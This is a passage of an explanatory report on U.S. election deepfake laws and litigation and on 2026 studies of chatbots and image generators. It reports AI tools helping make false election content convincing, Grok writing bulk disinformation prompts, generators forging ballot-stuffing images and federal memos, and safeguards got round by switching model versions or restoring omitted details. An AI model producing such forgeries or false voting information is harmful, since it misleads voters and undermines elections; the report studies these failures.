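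### Why labels are easier to defend than bans

The First Amendment gives political speech very strong protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* the Supreme Court held that even lies are generally protected. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts political speech because of its content, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A judge may ask why the state banned a false video when officials could have publicly corrected it or required a label.

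Panditharatne and colleagues expect courts to allow much more leeway for deepfake labels, which leave the video available, than for bans. They note that courts have upheld many campaign finance disclosure rules partly because, in the Supreme Court's words, such rules do not "prevent anyone from speaking".

The Center relies on a more lenient standard for the data that companies would have to publish. This standard lets the government require businesses to disclose "factual and uncontroversial" information about their terms and services. The Center reads the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, on social media laws in Florida and Texas, as a sign that most of the justices would apply this standard to many transparency rules for platforms. The number of deepfakes a company removed under its own policies seems to be factual and uncontroversial. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal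 appeals court that covers California, found *Moody* different from the case before it and temporarily blocked parts of a California transparency law.

The lenient standard fits campaign ads less well because they are political speech. Unlike a notice of who paid for the ad, a label calling a video manipulated makes the campaign discredit its own message. The two sides may also disagree about whether the video deserves the label.

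### The rulings in California and Minnesota

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video, labeled as parody, in which an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her as a "diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and signed two election deepfake laws that September. AB 2839 prohibited "materially deceptive" election content from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received such content sue. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later also sued.

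Judge John Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) because he found that California had not used the least restrictive means of protecting its elections. In August 2025 he ruled against both AB 2839 and AB 2655. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports the AB 2655 decision. According to The Washington Times (2025), that decision rested on Section 230, so it offers little guidance on how far states may regulate the speakers themselves.

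The ruling on AB 2839 matters more for the Center. Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, granted the challengers summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running case summary by Kohls's lawyers, gives his reasons. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, covered far more speech than necessary and let people sue without having suffered an injury. He also found it too vague, because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. California argued that satirists only had to add a disclaimer, but Mendez replied that this would "kill the joke".

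California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. In November, Gardner and Cleland still described AB 2839 as permanently struck down. A court had also struck down Hawaii's law that January.

These rulings expose some weak points in the Center's proposals but do not doom them. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, AB 2839 covered media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. The Center's definition is similar, so the definition alone will not keep a court from striking down a law. The Center's labeling rule is safer mainly because it applies to paid political advertisers and leaves their ads available. Given Mendez's remarks on disclaimers, lawmakers would still be wise to write the satire exemption into the law itself.

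The ban on vote-suppressing deepfakes is more likely to survive a court challenge than AB 2839 was. It requires knowledge and intent, and it applies when officials have little time to correct a lie. Gardner and Cleland note that Mendez himself suggested a narrow law against false statements about voting procedures might be constitutional. A ban on content that casts doubt on elections would be much riskier, because accusations of fraud are political speech even when false, and the state would be deciding which criticism of its own elections to punish.

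Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes has survived so far, but for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in February refused a state legislator's request to suspend the ban because the legislator had waited 16 months to ask. In a separate challenge by X, a judge put the constitutional claims on hold and let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

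That claim failed at an early stage in December 2025. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that the judge found X had not shown that the law could harm it in a way that gave it the right to sue. FindLaw explains that the law threatens users who spread deepfakes but not the platform. The ban was still in force in August 2026, when Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) listed it among current prohibitions. Neither decision settled whether the ban is constitutional, so they give supporters of deepfake bans little reassurance.

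### The free-speech objection

The most persuasive criticism of these laws is that they could cover ordinary campaign editing. Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, reminded senators that in 2012 critics accused Mitt Romney's campaign of cutting part of a speech by President Obama so that his line "you didn't build that" seemed to insult business owners. Under the Center's definition, that ad might need a label. Obama's and Romney's supporters would disagree about whether the edit changed his meaning, and a judge or state official, perhaps a partisan one, would have to decide in the middle of a campaign.

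Campaigns edit opponents' words all the time, so this would come up often. Cautious campaigns might label almost everything, and the Center itself warns that disclaimers lose their meaning when nearly every message carries one. Others might drop legitimate criticism to avoid a lawsuit. Lyons (2025) adds in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* that AI could greatly expand creative expression by making content easier to produce. The low costs that worry the Center also let people without campaign budgets make political satire. Cohn later represented the two free-speech groups in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which asks the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling against California.

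This is a good argument for raising the Center's threshold, perhaps by limiting labels to outright fabricated words or events. It is a much weaker argument against a ban on fake emergencies at polling places, which involve no dispute over what a politician meant.

Gardner and Cleland want laws to punish deceptive conduct regardless of the technology. These laws would target lies about voting procedures, fabricated endorsements and the impersonation of candidates or election officials. They would require proof of intent, focus on campaigns and their consultants, and rely on disclosure where it is enough. Much of this matches the Center's program, and the Center's labeling rule already covers fakes made without AI. Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona* likewise attacks California's law but praises Arizona's narrower disclosure rules, which the Center also cites as a pioneering example.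 Gardner and Cleland would go further than the Center on one point, since their rule against impersonating election officials could cover the forged memo if investigators traced it to a campaign or consultant.

Older laws do not always work, however. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant behind the Biden robocall for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot and that the national party had not sanctioned the primary. The FCC did fine him $6 million under caller-ID rules. The Center's proposed deepfake ban might not have led to a conviction either, because a cloned voice asking people to stay home depicts none of the three kinds of obstruction the ban lists. A conviction would be more likely under a law against lies about voting rules, since the call implied that people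 who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November.

### What lawmakers have enacted

States have acted quickly on deepfakes. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* reported that 31 states had election deepfake laws in July 2026, citing tracking by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Axios counted 29 a month later, perhaps because it left out California and Hawaii. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows bipartisan support in every state that has passed such a law.

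Most of these states require disclaimers only in the 90 days before an election, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Minnesota and Texas instead ban some deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. Texas passed its law in 2019 and Minnesota in 2023, well before the Center's agenda, so the total does not measure the Center's influence.

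The Center saw problems with these laws early. In 2024 it counted 151 state bills on deepfakes or deceptive media in seven months, a quarter of all state AI bills. NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* reported that its own review and the Center's analysis found most of the enacted laws broad enough to face tough court challenges. The defeats in California and Hawaii supported that finding. Tisler and Clapman (2024), in *Chatbots spread false information*, criticized state bills for dealing "almost exclusively" with deepfakes in political communications and neglecting other harms from false information. A recent example was Grok, X's chatbot, which had wrongly told users that Harris had missed ballot deadlines in several states.

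Congress has done far less. When the agenda appeared, a bill against lies about voting procedures had not received a vote since it was first referred to committee in 2021, and a bill to deny generative AI companies Section 230 protection had not got past committee. The Federal Election Commission declined to propose a rule against campaign deepfakes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. The FCC had proposed that broadcasters disclose the use of AI in political ads, but as of June 2026 federal law did not yet regulate deepfake ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

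Some members of Congress have also tried to stop the states. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) cites an attempt to put a ban on state AI regulation into that year's Republican budget bill. The Senate removed the ban after states complained. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reports that California's lawmakers were trying again in August, after an ad had shown Newsom operating a robotic party machine that picks the next governor. Few viewers would mistake the ad for a real event, so it would probably need no label under the Center's definition.

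## Tests of chatbots and image generators in 2026

Most deepfake laws apply to people who spread false content, but the Brennan Center has also studied the AI products themselves. In an early case, Grok falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had missed ballot deadlines in several states. Clapman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information*, explained that this led users to believe, wrongly, that Harris could not replace President Biden at the top of the ticket. Grok repeated the claim for more than a week, and election officials from the affected states called on X to make changes.

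The Brennan Center noted that chatbots other than Grok had also given wrong answers about how or when to vote, or had refused to say who won the 2020 election. But Grok's competitors had at least begun to send people with election questions to nonpartisan sites such as CanIVote.org. These reports came from incidents that somebody happened to notice, and two years later the Center ran its own tests.

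### How chatbots answered conspiracy theories

In August 2026, the Center published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* by Norden and six co-authors, based on tests that ran from February to August. The researchers tested whether chatbots would endorse election conspiracy theories, whether AI tools would produce fake evidence for them, and whether chatbots could recognize that evidence as fake. Norden discussed the results with Hendrix. Ahmed, who worked on the study, described them in October. The products Norden and Ahmed mention include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Meta AI and Runway. Neither says how many questions the chatbots answered or how the researchers rated the answers.

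In the first part, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, using the profiles and social media posts of real election deniers. They presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, noncitizen voting and mail ballot fraud, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. All six disputed every theory. Norden had expected worse results, because chatbots tend to flatter their users and often end up agreeing with them. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism while presenting the facts, which Norden considers more persuasive than telling people they are idiots.

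The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained a factual error, a broken link or a misleading citation. A third had a factual error and a third had a citation problem, so roughly one in six had both. The citation figure somewhat overstates the chatbots' errors, because many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. In one answer, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious user who caught that mistake might dismiss the rest of the answer.

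The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online extremism and disinformation, got similar results. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging responses to 22 percent of such claims, and Gemini to 18 percent. Someone looking for confirmation could take a hedge as encouragement. The perfect score in the Center's test may depend partly on whether its researchers counted hedges as rejections. ISD also found no clear link between how a model cited sources and how accurate it was.

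### Practical questions about voting

A chatbot can rebut a theory about voting machines with facts that many websites have repeated for years. A registration deadline is harder to get right because it varies by state and can change between elections. The Center did not test chatbots on such questions, but Norden pointed to other studies that had.

For the largest test, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the firm Dewey Digital put popular Google searches about 63 close races to seven AI products. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers more than 150,000 answers. In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated on some fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting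 questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. If the results were comparable, a chatbot can be good at refuting conspiracy theories but bad at explaining how to vote, so the Center's encouraging result on conspiracy theories is no reason to trust chatbots' voting instructions.

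Other tests produced very different error rates, largely because they measured different things. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-made voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent. CyberScoop covered a study in which ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, though omitting a minor candidate is a much smaller fault than giving the wrong election day. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* judged half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The later results don't show whether chatbots have improved since then, because the questions were different.

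A voter who believes a wrong deadline may lose her vote whether or not anyone meant to deceive her, so wrong answers about procedure matter for the same reason as the false polling dates in the Center's work on voter suppression. But the 5.9 percent is a share of test answers. The number of votes lost also depends on how many people asked, how many acted on the answer without checking it, and how many of those would otherwise have voted. Nobody has measured any of these for the midterms.

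### Producing fake evidence

The companies' chatbots did worse in the second part of the Center's study. When the researchers asked how to make false election content convincing, all the chatbots helped. The researchers then asked for a hundred image prompts, to see whether someone could produce such content in bulk. Most chatbots refused because the prompts would help spread disinformation. Grok wrote them, noting that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In a later run, it complied again without giving that reason.

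Every media tool produced some convincing fakes. These included a picture of a person stuffing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a depiction of a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools added government seals or real officials without being asked. The memo points to a weakness in the Center's main legislative proposals, which barely cover forged documents.

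In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) concluded that people could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models, partly because the safeguards were inconsistent. One version of ChatGPT insisted on marking a document as fictional, but a faster version did not. Other tools fulfilled the request but left out the incriminating detail, which the researchers found easy to restore.

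The finding that every tool produced some fakes is weaker than it may seem, because it doesn't show how often each tool did so. A tool that complied with only 5 percent of requests for deceptive images would have about a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one fake over 100 independent requests. A tool that complied with 95 percent of requests would also fail the test, though it would be far more dangerous if used carelessly. Neither Norden nor Ahmed gives a success rate for each product. The finding still matters because it establishes that a patient forger could get what he needed from any of the six image generators, and some purposes require only one good forgery.

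### Recognizing fakes and the California law

In the third part, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got this wrong, even about images they had made. Some linked the images to real events or credited them to real photographers. Such answers could do more damage than no answer, because they would give voters who doubted a picture a false reason to trust it.

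It is unclear from the two accounts whether the chatbots also judged genuine photographs. This matters because a chatbot could pass a test of only fakes by calling everything fake. Voters who relied on it would dismiss real evidence, which is the "liar's dividend" the Center warned about in 2023.

Provenance data can help identify AI-made images without relying on how they look. An image generator can record which product made an image, and when, in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. It can also add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image that special software can detect. Metadata is easier to read but may be lost when someone copies or reposts the image, while a watermark is more likely to survive.

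The California AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires companies to include provenance data in the images their products generate and to offer free public tools for detecting AI-made media. It does not require a format that other companies' products can read. If a voter asks a chatbot about a picture of ballot stuffing that another company's product made, the chatbot may be unable to read the provenance data or may not check for it. The detection tool from the company whose product made the picture would give the right answer, but the voter doesn't know which company that is. She would have to try one tool after another, and if none of them found anything, the picture could still have come from a generator that adds no provenance data.

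The Center tested chatbots again after the law took effect. Norden said in August that only Gemini had used the metadata and improved. Its answers were also suitably cautious, explaining what the metadata did or didn't show and telling the user to check other sources. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots still were not looking for the labels. The law had been in force for only two months, so it was too early to judge the law, but better labels alone will not fix the problem. Norden wants a common standard, or tools that can read every company's marks.

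These failures could also affect people who never ask a chatbot about a picture. According to ISD, social media platforms now rely heavily on language models to check facts and moderate posts.

### The October retests

In October the Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) and Ahmed reported the main changes.

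| Company | Spring 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes, and its fast version was the more permissive | Cartoons replaced realistic scenes, and the slower version refused to make a fake government memo | Safer |
| Google | Gemini put a visible watermark on its images | Images were more realistic and had only an invisible watermark | Less safe |
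| Meta | Meta AI refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | It made the order, with some garbled text | Less safe |
| Makers of the other three generators | They produced fake election material | They did much the same | Little change |

These results don't support the title of *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). Meta AI is the only generator that clearly became more willing, and the example is a single document. Gemini had already made fakes in the spring, but people will find the new ones harder to recognize. ChatGPT became less willing. The article accurately says in its summary that only one company showed real safety improvements, which is worrying in itself.

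Two rounds of tests in one year are also too short a history to support "than ever." Earlier studies by other groups found that AI tools often complied, but each study used different tools and prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported in 2024 that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. In an early test of Grok, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sources, used 20 false narratives from the news. Grok made misleading images for 16 of them, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL-E for two. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* described a later test in which researchers asked six generators to show public figures at a protest. Grok had almost no limits, OpenAI's video app Sora had strict ones, and ChatGPT, whose rules OpenAI had loosened, allowed about half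 of the figures.

OpenAI's record is less clear than the retest suggests. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. DALL-E's rate in the earlier test was 10 percent. The two tests covered different subjects, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the choice of prompts alone. The improvement the Center found was in scenes of election fraud, so OpenAI may have tightened its rules on fraud but not on candidates. NewsGuard's test of OpenAI, the only company the Center praised, is therefore the best support for the Center's headline.

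### New falsehoods and old themes

Chatbots are good at refuting old theories partly because so much has been written against those theories. It is less clear how they will handle new lies, but Norden is fairly optimistic. He told Hendrix he would bet that false stories about the 2026 results would repeat the themes of 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, because people respond to what they have heard before. If so, a chatbot that can explain why mail ballot fraud is rare can also answer a new allegation of it.

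The record from 2026 partly supports him. In June, *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) debunked a picture of someone supposedly stuffing a California ballot box. Ballot stuffing is an old theme, but the Center's study suggests that a chatbot might reject the general theory and still accept the picture as real, so a familiar theme helps only if the chatbot also checks the evidence.

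Norden's prediction was about lies concerning the election system, so even if it is correct, it leaves out many of the lies that voters will hear. One example is the fake video about James Talarico, which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated. The video was about one candidate's conduct, and chatbots had no long history of fact-checks to draw on. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that such repetition could give an influence campaign more credibility than any social media post.

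By October 26, NewsGuard had tracked 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes, and only 14 alleged election fraud. Some of the other 18 may also have reused old themes, but the Center's test, which covered claims about rigged machines and illegal voting, would not have included them. The count does not show that every claim involved AI or measure how many voters saw or believed the claims.

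Chatbots also cite different sources when asked about candidates. Innovating for the Public Good found that reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 percent of citations to 4 percent when questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates. Local news rose to 31 percent, and partisan outlets and social media also gained. Local reporting may be the best source on a local candidate, but there may be little of it in the first hours after a fake appears. Chatbots most need to flag claims they can't confirm during those hours, and the Center has not yet tested whether they do.

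### Requests to the companies and the Munich accord

The Center asked companies to treat election content as a sensitive category, as they already do with some other subjects, and to apply the same rules in every version of a product. It also asked for chatbots that identify AI-made media more reliably, indicate uncertainty and direct voters to election offices and independent fact-checkers. Norden added that companies should plan for the possibility that federal agencies, which chatbots have treated as reliable, will publish false information about elections, but he said he didn't know what chatbots should do in that case.

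The most debatable request is for more outright refusals. The Center's exercise in Arizona used AI-made fakes to train election officials, and teachers, journalists and satirists may have equally good reasons to want them. OpenAI's switch to cartoons is a sensible compromise, since a cartoon of ballot stuffing can make a joke or illustrate a lesson but won't pass as evidence. Cartoons would not help an election office that wanted a realistic exercise, though. Refusals also would not stop a forger who uses a downloadable model with its safeguards removed.

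No AI company had consulted the Center before the study. The Center contacted all the major companies on the day of publication, and Norden said a few days later that everyone who had replied was willing to talk. OpenAI then closed the gap between its two versions of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that the study may have prompted the change, but the Center's accounts don't establish this, and companies change their models often.

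The companies had made much bigger promises before. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than a dozen other technology companies pledged to detect and counter AI content that could harm elections. WHDH mentioned the pledge a month later in *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*, a story about how easily people could still make such content. Before that year's European elections, AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group, tested image generators again. Kayser-Bril reported in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers were not following safety measures they had recently announced.

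By August 2026, the accord's website was gone, as far as Norden could tell. He had seen no recent reporting on whether the signatories had kept their promises, and he thought a changed political environment had relieved many of them of the pressure to do so.
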